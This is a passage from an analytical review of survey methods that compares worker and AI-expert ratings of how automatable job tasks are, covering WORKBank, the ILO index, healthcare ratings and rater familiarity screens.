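The line between domain workers and AI developers is also not always clear. A credit analyst who uses AI every day meets the weekly-use rule that Ranjit and colleagues set for their developers. Lawyers who review AI-written material as part of their job judge finished AI work in a field they know, which is what Mertens and colleagues asked their raters to do.

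Whether someone uses AI is a crude measure of what they know about it. A credit analyst who has asked a chatbot to polish some emails may count as a user without having learned anything about how well AI does credit analysis. A colleague who counts as a non-user may have tried it on twenty loan files and given up because it kept misreading the accounts.

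## When both groups rate the same work

To find out whether domain workers and AI specialists judge tasks differently, researchers have to ask both groups the same question about the same work. The review *AI and jobs* gives reasons to expect a difference. Experts may be too optimistic about AI's progress, while workers may overestimate or underestimate AI because they fear for their jobs or don't know what it can do. A handful of studies have compared workers with experts of some kind, but in the main ones the unit of work, the question, or what the raters knew about each other's answers also changed.

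### Healthcare work in 2019

Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, surveyed 150 healthcare practitioners about the activities that make up their own jobs. They compared the answers with those of 156 technical experts whom Duckworth, Graham and Osborne had surveyed earlier. Both groups judged whether technology existed "today" that could automate the work, on the same scale from 1 (not automatable) to 4 (completely automatable). They answered at least three years before ChatGPT appeared, so their scores are useful now only as evidence about raters.

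Frühwirt and Duckworth combined the practitioners' 2,608 ratings and trained a Gaussian process on the results, as in the earlier study, so activities with similar profiles get similar scores. Across 191 healthcare activities, the practitioners' scores averaged 2.26 and the technical experts' 2.54. The averages differ by just over a quarter of a step on a scale where 2 means that a human does most of the work and 3 means that technology could do most of it.

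| Activity | Practitioners | Technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Process medical billing information | 2.57 | 3.31 |
| Enter patient or treatment data into computers | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Operate on patients to treat conditions | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Schedule medical facility use | 1.96 | 2.93 |
| Diagnose medical conditions | 2.12 | 2.66 |
| Maintain client records | 2.15 | 1.82 |
| Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement | 1.75 | 1.38 |
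| Conduct research on organizational behaviour | 1.93 | 1.19 |

The technical experts' scores are almost a full step above the practitioners' for operating on patients, but below them for counselling. This reversal may occur because the practitioners' scores cover a much narrower range, from 1.75 to 2.57, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the technical experts. It need not reflect what practitioners know about counselling, such as how much of a session follows a standard questionnaire.

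Imagine that the practitioners agreed with the technical experts about the order of all 191 activities and the relative distances between them, and that their scores differed only in average and spread. Each practitioner score would then be

2.26 + (0.18 ÷ 0.47) × (technical score − 2.54)

For counselling, this gives 1.82, close to the actual 1.75, so the narrower range is enough to explain the reversal. For operating on patients, it gives 2.46, well above the actual 2.10, so the groups do seem to have differed on that task.

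The practitioner score for surgery, 2.1, may reveal little about what surgeons think of operating. Immunizing patients, prescribing treatments and weighing treatment options have the same score, but doctors are unlikely to think that surgery and vaccination are equally easy to automate. The model works from the profiles of whole occupations, so it has probably given much of medical work a common score.

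Still, 2.1 looks closer to the truth than 3.05. Surgeons were using robots in 2019, but they steered them by hand. Frühwirt and Duckworth nevertheless listed operating on patients as something technology could already automate. Their chart used the technical experts' ratings for what could be automated and the practitioners' ratings for what should be. If they had used the practitioners' ratings for both, surgery would probably have landed in a different quarter of the chart.

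A more serious problem is that the two sets of scores were produced differently. The practitioners directly rated every work activity in their occupation. The technical experts had rated only a few tasks per occupation. The researchers derived activity labels from those ratings and used the model to fill in the rest. Some of the "technical expert" scores for healthcare may therefore not come from any expert's answer about that activity.

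The scores show signs of this. "Develop medical treatment plans" has a technical score of 2.71, while "Develop treatment plans for patients or clients" has 1.72. Practitioners scored the same two activities 2.11 and 2.12. Entering patient data is mostly automatable according to the technical scores, but maintaining client records mostly isn't. Machine-learning researchers are unlikely to believe that. More likely, the activities worded with "clients" belong to counsellors, social workers and similar occupations, and the model gave their paperwork the same low score as the rest of their work.

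Frühwirt and Duckworth conclude that technical experts are more optimistic than healthcare workers about what technology can automate. The difference in averages is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), so it is unlikely to come from random variation between activities. But the test can't separate the effect of who answered from the effect of how the researchers calculated the scores.

In the German tax survey by Brüll and colleagues, the gap ran in the same direction, with nearly all of the tax advisors giving estimates below the expert benchmark. This adds less support than it seems to, because here too the researchers compared a direct overall judgement from the profession with a figure calculated from ratings of separate tasks. Perhaps anyone would give lower answers when judging a large piece of work as a whole than when judging it in parts. To rule that out, a study would need workers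 and specialists to rate the same units.

Frühwirt and Duckworth also asked the practitioners how desirable it would be to automate each activity completely. Activities rated more desirable to automate tended to be rated more automatable too, though the correlation was weak (0.29). Asking both questions let the researchers check for this correlation, and they thought personal preferences might have influenced the automatability ratings.

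### WORKBank and the Human Agency Scale

The largest recent comparison lacks one of those two questions. Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues built WORKBank, a database of 844 tasks from 104 occupations, with ratings from 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. It includes only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month. The researchers recruited workers through Prolific, the freelance platform Upwork and LinkedIn, and had them rate only tasks they had done themselves. Of the experts, whom the researchers found by word of mouth, 25 were doctoral students, six were postdoctoral researchers, six were professors and 15 were from industry. At least two experts rated each task.

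For each task, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do it for them and how much they and the system would need to collaborate. Experts rated how far current AI agents could automate the task and how much human involvement it would require.

Shao and colleagues devised the *Human Agency Scale* to rate how much a person is involved in a task, whereas earlier scales, such as the levels of automation for self-driving cars, rate how much the machine can do.

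| Level | Answer offered to workers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | No collaboration needed | The agent handles the whole task alone |
| H2 | Limited collaboration | The agent does best with a little human input |
| H3 | Moderate collaboration | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Considerable collaboration | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully |
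| H5 | Essential collaboration | The agent can't function unless a person is involved throughout |

Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to *augmentation*, in which AI helps a person instead of replacing them. They stress that higher levels are neither better nor worse than lower ones.

At H3, the middle of the scale, the agent may well be able to finish the task alone, but the result is better when a person works with it. At H4 and H5, the agent fails without a person. If an agent can write an acceptable credit analysis that an experienced analyst could improve considerably, the task would belong at H3. A researcher could easily misclassify that task by counting everything from H3 upwards as work AI can't do.

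Shao and colleagues compared the level of human involvement that most workers chose for each task with the level that most experts chose. The two levels matched on 26.9% of the 844 tasks. The workers' level was higher on 47.5%, and the experts' level was higher on about 25.6%.

If both groups had picked among the five levels evenly and at random, they would have matched on 20% of tasks, since for any level the workers chose, the experts would have had a one-in-five chance of choosing the same one. A match of 26.9% is therefore not much better than guessing. It may not be better at all, because the groups didn't spread their choices evenly. H3 was the workers' most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and many occupations had most of their ratings near the middle in both groups. Suppose each group had put half of the tasks at H3 and spread the rest evenly over the other four levels,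 without regard to what the tasks were. The expected match would be

0.5² + 4 × 0.125² ≈ 0.31

These proportions are invented, but they show that 20% is a low threshold. However, counting only exact matches is strict, because a task that workers rate H3 and experts rate H2 counts as a mismatch, just like one they rate H5 and H1.

The direction of the mismatches is more informative. Workers chose the higher level almost twice as often as experts did, on roughly 400 tasks compared with about 216. If both groups had chosen at random, each would have chosen the higher level on about 40% of tasks.

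Disagreement was greatest in occupations where experts thought people were hardly needed. Experts rated 16 occupations as predominantly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Five of those 16 were among the ten occupations where the two groups' ratings differed most. This is partly because when experts choose the lowest level on the scale, workers can only agree or choose a higher one.

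### What workers want and what AI can do

Shao and colleagues also compared how much workers wanted a task automated with how far experts thought current AI could automate it, and found a correlation of only 0.17. They told workers to assume that an AI system could do the whole task and asked only how much they would want it to do so. The correlation therefore doesn't measure whether workers and experts agree about what AI can do.

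A credit analyst who thinks that today's AI would ruin a loan file can therefore still answer "entirely". Editors rated their desire to automate the writing of stories, articles and newsletters at an average of 1.60 on the five-point scale, one of the lowest scores in the database, though they may well have known that AI could produce an article in seconds. Tax preparers gave the maximum of 5.00 to scheduling appointments with clients, presumably because they find it a nuisance. Workers wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks that made them worry more about losing their job (−0.22). The correlation between desire and capability could have been close to zero even if workers and experts had agreed perfectly about AI's abilities.

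Workers' ratings of desire may still reflect some opinion about capability. When Shao and colleagues asked workers in a spoken interview how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable. Someone with such doubts may find it hard to imagine an AI that does the task completely, and may give a low rating because they expect it to make mistakes. Nobody can tell how much this affects the ratings.

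Shao and colleagues don't present the low correlation as a dispute about capability. They use the two ratings to sort tasks into four zones:

- **Green light**, where workers want automation and experts think AI is capable (43% of tasks).
- **Red light**, where AI is capable but workers don't want automation (32%).
- **R&D opportunity**, where workers want automation but AI isn't yet capable (13%).
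- **Low priority**, where neither holds (13%).

The zones are useful only because desire and capability are different things. They can help a company decide which tools to build first, but they can't show whether workers or experts are better judges of what AI can do. To compare the two groups, Shao and colleagues would also have had to ask the workers how far current AI could automate each task.

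The Human Agency Scale ratings come closer to a comparison of judgements about capability, since both groups used the same five levels. Whether the ratings are such a comparison depends on how workers understood the question. Workers were asked what is needed, and the levels describe what an agent can manage, but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as what workers want.

A follow-up question suggests that workers' ratings could have expressed either a wish or a claim about AI. Workers who chose H3 or above could tick reasons why collaboration would be needed. Some reasons were about the work, such as its need for specific domain knowledge or physical actions. Another was that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". A worker who ticked only that reason was expressing a wish, while one who ticked only domain knowledge was making a claim about AI. Both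 would count equally among the 47.5% of tasks where workers chose more human involvement.

Other researchers have since interpreted the same question in both ways. Ranjit and colleagues describe it as a measure of desired collaboration. Ghia and colleagues use it to measure how much human involvement a task *requires*, and treat low answers as a sign that workers think automation is feasible. The two papers appear to use the same answers, since both describe 202 workers, recruited on Prolific, who answered the question about 171 tasks, and the papers share two authors.

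The literal wording favours the second reading. If workers took the question literally, they disagreed with the experts about what AI agents could do in early 2025, and usually thought the agents needed more help. If they answered with their preferences instead, the two groups may not have disagreed about capability at all. We can't tell from the data which they did, and it may have varied from worker to worker. A survey could avoid this problem by asking separately how much help the AI would need and how involved the worker would like to be.

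Ranjit and colleagues asked workers and 197 developers identically worded questions about the same 171 tasks, but their main comparison is about the character an AI system should have. The largest gap was on whether a system should be straightforward, as workers preferred, or polite, as developers intended, and it averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale across 16 sectors of the economy. These figures come from answers that GPT-4o gave in the role of workers and developers, but the people's own answers showed much the same pattern. This is good evidence that the two groups can think differently about the same task, but it doesn't show which group knows better whether AI can do it.

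### The International Labour Organization's index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, publishes an index of how exposed the world's occupations are to generative AI. For the 2025 version, *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each respondent rated how far AI could automate each of 35 tasks, using a slider from 0 to 100. After removing people who had mostly answered "don't know", the researchers had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task. They then compared these ratings with the views of a smaller group of experts.

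The two groups in this comparison can't accurately be called domain workers and AI specialists. Respondents rated tasks from their own occupational group, but there were only nine groups, all of them broad. "Professionals", for example, includes doctors, teachers and lawyers, so a teacher could be rating a lawyer's work. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own job. Half of the respondents said they never used generative AI.

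The experts came from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and Poland's labour ministry. Gmyrek and colleagues chose them for their understanding of labour markets and occupations, and deliberately did not require expertise in developing AI. They argue that technology experts tend to overstate what technology can do in workplaces. In their example, earlier forecasts rated work in clothing factories as easy to automate because it is routine, without allowing for how hard it is for a machine to stitch soft fabric.

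The researchers describe their procedure as "Delphi-style". In the *Delphi method*, experts first answer separately, then see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, usually over several rounds and without knowing who said what. This lets them learn from one another while making it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate. The ILO's version combined the survey, the experts and two language models:

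1. The researchers grouped similar tasks that had similar survey scores, and selected 608 tasks to represent the groups. The experts saw the survey average for each task and could keep it or enter a score of their own.
2. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 received both scores for each task, proposed a final one and justified it. The researchers averaged the two proposals.
3. The same models adjusted the other 2,253 tasks, using the reviewed tasks most similar to each as a guide.
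4. The researchers then used the adjusted scores as examples for a language model, which scored the tasks in the ILO's international classification. Where a score had changed by more than 25% since the 2023 index, the co-authors chose between the old and the new one. That applied to 364 tasks. They still disagreed about 64 of them, and discussed those as a group until they reached a consensus.

The experts revised many of the survey scores, and the direction depended on the kind of work. For manual occupations, such as craft workers, machine operators and farmers, they consistently gave lower scores than the respondents had. For clerical and professional work they lowered some scores and raised many others. These are some of the largest revisions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

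| Task | Survey average | Experts | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, including dealing and payouts | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing and starting up robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating finances for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of classes held with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

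The experts are right about welding if the question is about generative AI, since a chatbot can't weld. But factories have used welding robots for decades, and some respondents may have had those in mind. Respondents saw an explanation of the difference between generative AI and other AI before they began rating, and the ends of the slider referred to generative AI. However, the instruction above the tasks was to rate how far "artificial intelligence" could automate them. A score of 0.43 could be a sensible answer about automation in general, so the gap may have little to do with who knows more about welding.

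That explanation doesn't work for household budgets, which the experts scored much higher than the respondents did. The respondents may have underrated what a language model can do with figures and a template, which would be expected given that half of them never used such tools. They may also have known about difficulties that the experts overlooked, such as clients who don't know what they spend. The ILO didn't test any AI system on the tasks, so we can't tell from its data which group was more accurate.

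The experts' ratings were also not independent of the survey, because the experts could see its averages. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, an effect known as *anchoring*. Leaving a score alone also took less effort than changing it. The experts might therefore have differed more from the respondents if they had rated the tasks blind. This matters less for the index than for a comparison of the two groups, because the index was meant to give each task one reasonable score.

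The arbitration has a similar weakness. The researchers told the models that one group had practical knowledge of the work, because its members worked in the same occupational groups, and that the other had more theoretical knowledge of technology and labour markets. They chose this wording so that the models wouldn't automatically favour the experts. The description was generous to the first group, whose members mostly hadn't done the tasks. The two models' final scores correlated at 0.96, which Gmyrek and colleagues regard as high agreement. But both models had received the same two scores for each task, so their final scores would probably be similar even if both of the original scores were wrong.

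In the healthcare study, machine-learning and robotics experts gave surgery far higher scores than practitioners did, while the ILO's labour-market specialists gave welding far lower scores than survey respondents did. Much of this difference on hands-on work probably arises because the healthcare study asked about any technology and the ILO asked about generative AI. It would still be a mistake to correct worker ratings upwards on the assumption that experts are always more optimistic, because the two groups of experts had different expertise and were answering different questions.

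### Panels that mix both groups

Researchers can also put workers and specialists on the same panel, as Stephany and Lorenz (2021) did for Austria in *The Future of Employment Revisited*. In the winter of 2017–18, they surveyed 21 experts in machine learning and AI and 14 representatives of companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail. For each of the country's 100 most common professions, every participant answered a yes-or-no question about whether technology would take over a significant part of its characteristic tasks within ten years.

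Stephany and Lorenz wanted both groups because machine-learning experts know the science but may not know the settings in which people would use it. A bank's chatbot, for example, may be technically ready while some customers still prefer to talk to a person. This is a good reason to include industry in a ten-year forecast of what will happen, but a weaker one for judging only what AI can do, since a customer's preference doesn't change that. The company representatives also hadn't necessarily done the jobs they rated.

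The study can't show whether the groups disagreed, because Stephany and Lorenz pooled the two groups' answers. For their main analysis, they kept a profession only if at least 75% of the experts gave the same answer, and 45 of the 100 passed. If all 35 experts answered, at least 27 had to agree, so even if all 21 AI experts gave the same answer, at least six of the 14 industry representatives had to agree with them. The rule therefore removed any profession on which the two groups took opposite sides, along with those that split opinion within both groups. The professions on which industry knowledge might have corrected the AI experts, or vice versa, are probably among the 55 removed.

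Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, propose a more ambitious panel in a chapter for the OECD. It would include computer scientists who know AI and robotics, people who hold the jobs in question, and industrial-organizational psychologists, who study what jobs require and how well people perform them. The members would make their judgements together. For a particular task, they might estimate how much effort it would take to develop an AI system that could replace or assist the worker.

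A mixed group is well suited to that question. A credit analyst can explain that a small family firm's accounts often leave out loans from the owner, and that a loan committee will ask about them. A computer scientist can then estimate what it would take to build a system that detects such gaps. If the two filled in separate questionnaires, the computer scientist would rate a simpler task than the real one, and averaging their answers wouldn't correct the error.

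Rating together can also hide disagreement, because a job holder may defer to a computer scientist on anything that sounds technical, even when the difficulty lies in the job itself. The panel might then report one member's opinion as a unanimous view. Researchers could guard against this by borrowing from the Delphi method and recording each member's rating before and after the discussion. The first ratings would show whether workers and specialists disagree, and comparing them with the second would show who changed their mind, though not who was right.

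Dorsey and Oppler write that consistent judgements are necessary but not enough to establish validity, and that researchers would have to compare the judgements with how AI systems carry out the work. Since that would be expensive in occupations where AI is new, they suggest including some occupations in which automated systems have already begun to spread. For instance, a panel could rate the work of tax clerks, and the researchers could then observe which tasks the software in a tax office does and which the clerks still do.

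## Screening raters for familiarity with the task

Researchers who want credit analysts to rate credit analysis usually recruit them on an online platform, where people describe their own jobs. Some recruits have the right job title but have never done the task, and a few have no connection to the job. Many surveys therefore use a *familiarity screen*, a rule that admits raters, or keeps tasks, only if the rater reports or shows enough knowledge of the task. Ranjit and colleagues used one because people who don't know a task can only speculate about it. Their screen also strongly affected which tasks they studied.

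### From 18,796 tasks to 171

| Step | Tasks left | Occupations left |
|---|---|---|
| Full O*NET list | 18,796 | 923 |
| Computer-based work, plus exempted occupations | 10,131 | 512 |
| Occupation matches a job category on Prolific | 4,473 | 209 |
| At most ten tasks per occupation | 2,078 | 209 |
| At least three workers very familiar with the task | 171 | 22 |

The first filter was for computer use, not familiarity. Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each occupation mainly involves computer use and whether a person could complete each task on a computer. The model wrongly dropped some occupations, such as nursing, so the researchers exempted 427 occupations from the filter. The exemptions were broad and included restaurant cooks and dancers.

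The second cut depended on Prolific, which lets researchers select participants by broad "work function", such as legal work or finance. The researchers matched occupations to 21 of these functions and dropped the rest. This step seems to have removed credit analysts, who were on the list of exemptions but are not among the occupations matched to finance, which include budget analysts and loan officers. Their omission is probably not evidence of how well anyone on Prolific knows credit analysis.

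To keep the survey short, the researchers then took at most ten tasks from each occupation, favouring tasks that people do often and that are rated as exposed to AI on a patent-based index.

The study used familiarity only in the last round of task selection. In a preliminary survey, workers had to belong to one of the 21 functions, pass attention checks and report being highly familiar with at least one task in their occupation. 202 workers met these criteria. A task stayed in the study if at least three of them called it "very familiar" or "extremely familiar".

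Of the 2,078 tasks, 8% passed. In 187 of the 209 occupations, no task passed. The other 22 occupations had at most 220 tasks between them, and 171 of those (at least 78%) passed. If the rule had mainly removed obscure tasks, most occupations should have kept a few familiar ones. This suggests that the number of recruits from each occupation mattered more than how well people knew each task.

### What the three-person rule selects

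Suppose every recruit from an occupation has the same chance, p, of calling a task very familiar, and that they answer independently. With n recruits, the chance that at least three of them do so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The three subtracted terms are the chances that nobody, exactly one person and exactly two people call it very familiar.

| Chance that a recruit knows the task well | 2 recruits | 3 recruits | 6 recruits | 10 recruits |
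|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 3% | 26% | 62% |
| 60% | 0% | 22% | 82% | 99% |
| 90% | 0% | 73% | over 99% | over 99% |

A task that 60% of recruits know well passes 22% of the time with three recruits and 82% of the time with six. With only two recruits, no task can pass, even if both know it well. A task that 30% of people in a common job know well, screened with ten recruits, has almost as good a chance of passing as one that 90% of people in a rarer job know well, screened with three.

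Within an occupation, the screening rule favours well-known tasks, and everyone who rates a task has at least claimed to know it. But the rule also favours jobs that are common on Prolific, and how common a job is there doesn't measure how well anyone knows its tasks.

Many of the 171 tasks probably only just met the minimum of three raters. Ghia and colleagues, who used the same workers and tasks, report 620 ratings, or about 3.6 per task. If every task kept at least three raters, at least 64 tasks had exactly three. Another round of recruitment would probably have produced a noticeably different list of tasks.

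### Less guessing, fewer kinds of work

The remaining tasks come from 12 of O*NET's 22 sectors. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that their selection omits tasks that matter in practice, especially specialised or licensed work that participants reported knowing little about. They say their tasks are spread across sectors roughly as US employment is, but acknowledge gaps within sectors. Those gaps must be large, because the 22 occupations covered average fewer than two per sector.

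A narrow list of tasks is fine for comparing workers with developers, as long as both groups rate the same tasks. It's a much bigger problem for estimating how much of all work AI could do. Suppose AI can do 60% of common tasks and 30% of specialised ones, and each kind makes up half of all work. The true figure is 45%. If nine-tenths of the tasks that pass the screen are common ones, the survey's estimate will be 57% even if every rating is correct, and adding more raters per task won't fix it. If AI were better at specialised work, the estimate would be too low instead.

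The narrow list also limits what the researchers could check. Before having GPT-4o rate all 10,131 tasks, they compared its answers with people's, but they had people's answers for only 171 tasks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o's answers match people's in the other 490 occupations.

### Lower bars and different tests

Shao and colleagues used a much easier screen for WORKBank, asking workers "Have you done this task before?" Anyone who answered "no" skipped the remaining questions about that task. A person who did a credit analysis once, ten years ago, could truthfully answer "yes". Workers also described their skill at the task as novice, average or expert, but novices could still rate it.

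Shao and colleagues also required a minimum number of raters, but per occupation rather than per task. They kept an occupation only if at least ten people from it took part, which left 104 of the original 287 occupations but 1,500 of the 1,678 participants. The 183 excluded occupations therefore had about one participant each on average. So an easy familiarity question doesn't prevent a bias towards common jobs if each occupation also needs a minimum number of raters. The easy question did allow for unusual tasks within common jobs, because a task didn't need three people who knew it very well.

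In their survey of workers who graded finished AI work, Mertens and colleagues required participants to have at least six months' experience in the occupation, which excluded 13.7% of those who tried to take part. Someone can work as a credit analyst for six months without ever presenting a case to a loan committee, but participants chose their own task from a list for their occupation, so they could avoid tasks they didn't know.

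In the same survey, the researchers also asked participants after the grading whether they'd had enough information and context to do it accurately, and discarded the answers of anyone who said no. Asking afterward makes sense because people often find out how little they know about a task only when they try to judge a specific piece of work.

Mertens and colleagues discarded about 43% of the data they first collected, based on these rules, attention checks and tests for careless answers. They then collected replacements and ended up with 6,648 tasks. Researchers can therefore screen strictly and still cover many tasks, if they can pay to keep recruiting. The survey also needed far fewer people per task, because one person graded all five AI answers to each sample assignment and no task had more than two assignments.

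### A quiz with a pass mark

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) gave their participants a scored quiz, but it didn't test their familiarity with their jobs or with AI.

In the study, researchers asked employees which mental abilities their work requires, to compare the answers with the measured strengths of AI systems. Participants first chose the five work activities most important to their job. They then learned about 18 abilities, such as working memory and theory of mind (working out what other people think and feel). Each came with a definition, examples and a picture. In the quiz, participants matched the abilities to what they had just learned. Finally, for each of their five activities, they designed a "robot helper" by picking the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among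 them.

The researchers collected 539 responses and removed 66 because the participant scored below 50% on the quiz, 59 because they were incomplete, and four because the participant finished in under ten minutes, which left 410. The pass mark was lenient, since a participant could get nine abilities wrong and still pass if the quiz covered each ability once.

The quiz tested whether people had paid attention and understood the survey's vocabulary. This matters because someone who confuses semantic memory (knowing facts) with procedural memory (knowing how to do things) can't divide the points sensibly, however well they know their job. Surveys about AI capability could do the same, for example with a short quiz on the Human Agency Scale to check that raters don't take H3 to mean that the AI would fail alone.

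Such a quiz could also exclude the wrong people. An excellent warehouse worker might do badly on questions about psychological terms that a graduate with little experience of the work could learn in minutes.

Prunty and colleagues did little to test whether raters knew the work itself, but they also asked raters for less demanding judgments than a capability survey does. They argue that workers may be poor at predicting what an AI system can do, but are well placed to say what their own work requires.

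### Can people judge their own familiarity?

Apart from the quiz, all these screens rely mainly on what raters say about themselves. Such claims are easy to check in programming, because it's easy to test whether someone can read code. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey of 129 people who had said they could program. They saw a few lines of simplified code that printed "hello world" backwards, and only 33 correctly said what the output would be.

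Danilova and colleagues then wrote 16 short questions and tried them on several groups, including 52 people from the platform Clickworker who listed programming as a skill. They would have excluded 42% of the Clickworker group from a study of programmers.

Some of those people may have lied, since surveys for programmers tend to pay more. Others may have made an honest mistake. Danilova and colleagues point out that people who use Excel or write HTML might think of themselves as programmers. Similarly, a car dealer who looks up buyers' credit scores might honestly claim to be very familiar with analyzing credit data.

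The problem is probably smaller when people rate ordinary tasks from their own jobs, because they have less reason to exaggerate. But the design of a screen can give them a reason to misreport their familiarity. In the survey by Ranjit and colleagues, only people who claimed high familiarity went on to the paid main survey, so anyone who guessed this rule would have been tempted to exaggerate. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, answering "no" let participants skip more than a dozen questions, so a person in a hurry might have denied knowing a task they did every week.

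Knowledge questions avoid the reliance on self-report, but bad ones exclude real experts. Danilova and colleagues tested their questions on 50 people they knew could program, and 15 of them failed one about hexadecimal numbers. A question about which website they used most for help with programming worked much better. All 50 chose Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, while only six of 100 people in the non-programmer group did. The question was easy for anyone who did the work and hard to guess for anyone who didn't. (It has probably aged badly, now that so many programmers ask an AI model.)

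A survey of 104 occupations would need screening questions for each one, and somebody would have to test them on people who certainly do the job. Cheating has also become easier. Danilova and colleagues tested their eight best questions on 47 people from Clickworker who hadn't listed programming as a skill, and offered them two euros for every correct answer, however they found it. Anyone repeating that test today would have to assume that participants who cheated would use a chatbot.

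### Developers rarely face the same screen

Researchers usually require workers to say that they know the task, but seldom require this of AI specialists. Ranjit and colleagues had developers rate the same 171 tasks as workers. The developers had to use AI every week, but the paper reports no check on whether they knew the tasks. Without such a check, 197 developers could give ten ratings each, or about 11.5 per task, while a slightly larger group of workers gave 3.6 per task.

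Shao and colleagues chose their 52 experts for their background in AI, again without reporting a check on their knowledge of the tasks. At least two experts rated each of the 844 tasks, so each expert rated more than 32 on average. Few people can have done that many tasks from a list that includes the work of tax preparers, travel agents and editors.

The workers in these studies didn't have to show they knew anything about AI. Each group was screened only on the subject it was already likely to know. When the two groups disagree, the specialists may know something about AI that the workers don't, or they may be picturing an easier task.

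Requiring developers to be "very familiar" with fundraising or drafting wills would exclude nearly all of them, but researchers could still ask them how familiar they are with each task. If developers who know a task rate it much as workers do, and other developers don't, then knowledge of the task probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the two groups.

### Whether a screen changes the ratings

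None of these surveys reports its ratings both with and without its familiarity screen, though two of the studies come close. Such comparisons are hard to find elsewhere.

Mertens and colleagues could directly verify that some of their participants had worked in the occupation. Their answers didn't differ meaningfully from those of participants who had passed only the survey's indirect checks. This is some evidence that few impostors got through, or that they had little effect on the results. But both groups had passed the screen, so the comparison can't show how the excluded 13.7% would have answered. The participants were also grading finished work, which gives an inexperienced rater more information than a one-line task description.

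Prunty and colleagues compared people they had recruited through employers, whose jobs were therefore fairly certain, with people from Prolific, who reported their own jobs. The two groups gave similar weights to the different abilities for a given work activity, with an average correlation of 0.80, which was about as high as the random variation in the answers allowed. However, planning, memory and language ranked near the top for almost every activity, so even someone who knew little about a particular job could have given a fairly typical answer. Both groups had also passed the quiz.

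In data from Shao and colleagues, workers with more than ten years in their occupation rated their desire for AI to do their tasks 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale than workers with one or two years did, after adjusting for age, income and other factors. Workers with less than a year didn't differ reliably from those with one or two. A minimum-experience rule that excluded only beginners would therefore have made little difference to the average rating, while one that required ten years might have raised it slightly. But these ratings are about what workers want, and judgements of what AI can do might follow a different pattern.

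Even if excluded raters do answer differently, the overall average may hardly change:

average of all raters − average of those kept = f × (average of those removed − average of those kept)

where f is the share of raters that the screen removes. If it removes 14% of them, and they rate AI half a point higher than the rest, the average changes by only 0.07 points. For a single task with three raters, one of whom should have been excluded, the change is 0.17 points. A screen may therefore matter more for ratings of individual tasks than for a figure that covers the whole economy, unless it also changes which tasks are in the sample.

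To measure both effects, researchers could let everyone rate the tasks, whatever their familiarity, and apply the screen afterwards:

1. On the same tasks, compare the ratings of people who pass the screen with those of people who fail it. Use equal numbers of each, since a smaller panel's average varies more by chance.
2. Using everyone's ratings, compare the tasks that pass with those that don't. This shows how much the screen changes the result by changing the list of tasks.
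3. Have an AI system attempt a random sample of both kinds of task, ask people with verified experience to grade the results, and check whose predictions were closer.

Some of the data may already exist. The large Polish survey from 2025 let people rate tasks whether or not they did similar ones at work, and recorded whether they did, so it could support the first comparison. WORKBank could show whether novices and experts at a task answer differently, but people who had never done a task skipped the questions about it, so it has no ratings from them.

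The third step would be the most expensive because it needs finished AI work and people to grade it, but it is the only step that can show whether familiar raters are more accurate or just agree more with one another.

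## Whether experience with AI makes judgements more accurate

Studies that require their developers to use AI every week assume that regular use makes people better raters. There is good evidence that heavy users give AI higher ratings, at least on some questions, but much less evidence about whether those ratings are more accurate. In the most careful test so far, people who knew the work and had used AI tools were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

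### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from August 2026 in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, put mostly the same questions to its own employees and to a sample of US adults. Of the Americans who used AI in their jobs, 26% said that it cut the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now, compared with only 5% of US workers.

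But they largely agreed about what AI can do now. A Korean-language summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes a question about eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. The groups' answers differed more about the future, with 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

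If daily contact with AI simply raised people's opinion of it, the staff should have rated today's AI higher too. Some of the agreement may be due to tasks that were easy to judge, since most people probably know that AI can write an email. Still, the size of the gap seems to depend on the question. It was small when everyone judged whether AI can do the same tasks today, and large when people judged their own work or what AI will be able to do in 2030.

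People who answered the question about time savings weren't all judging the same task. An Anthropic engineer may have thought of writing tests for a program, while an office manager may have thought of rewording a letter. Both could be right about their own example, so the gap between 59% and 26% needn't reflect any disagreement about AI.

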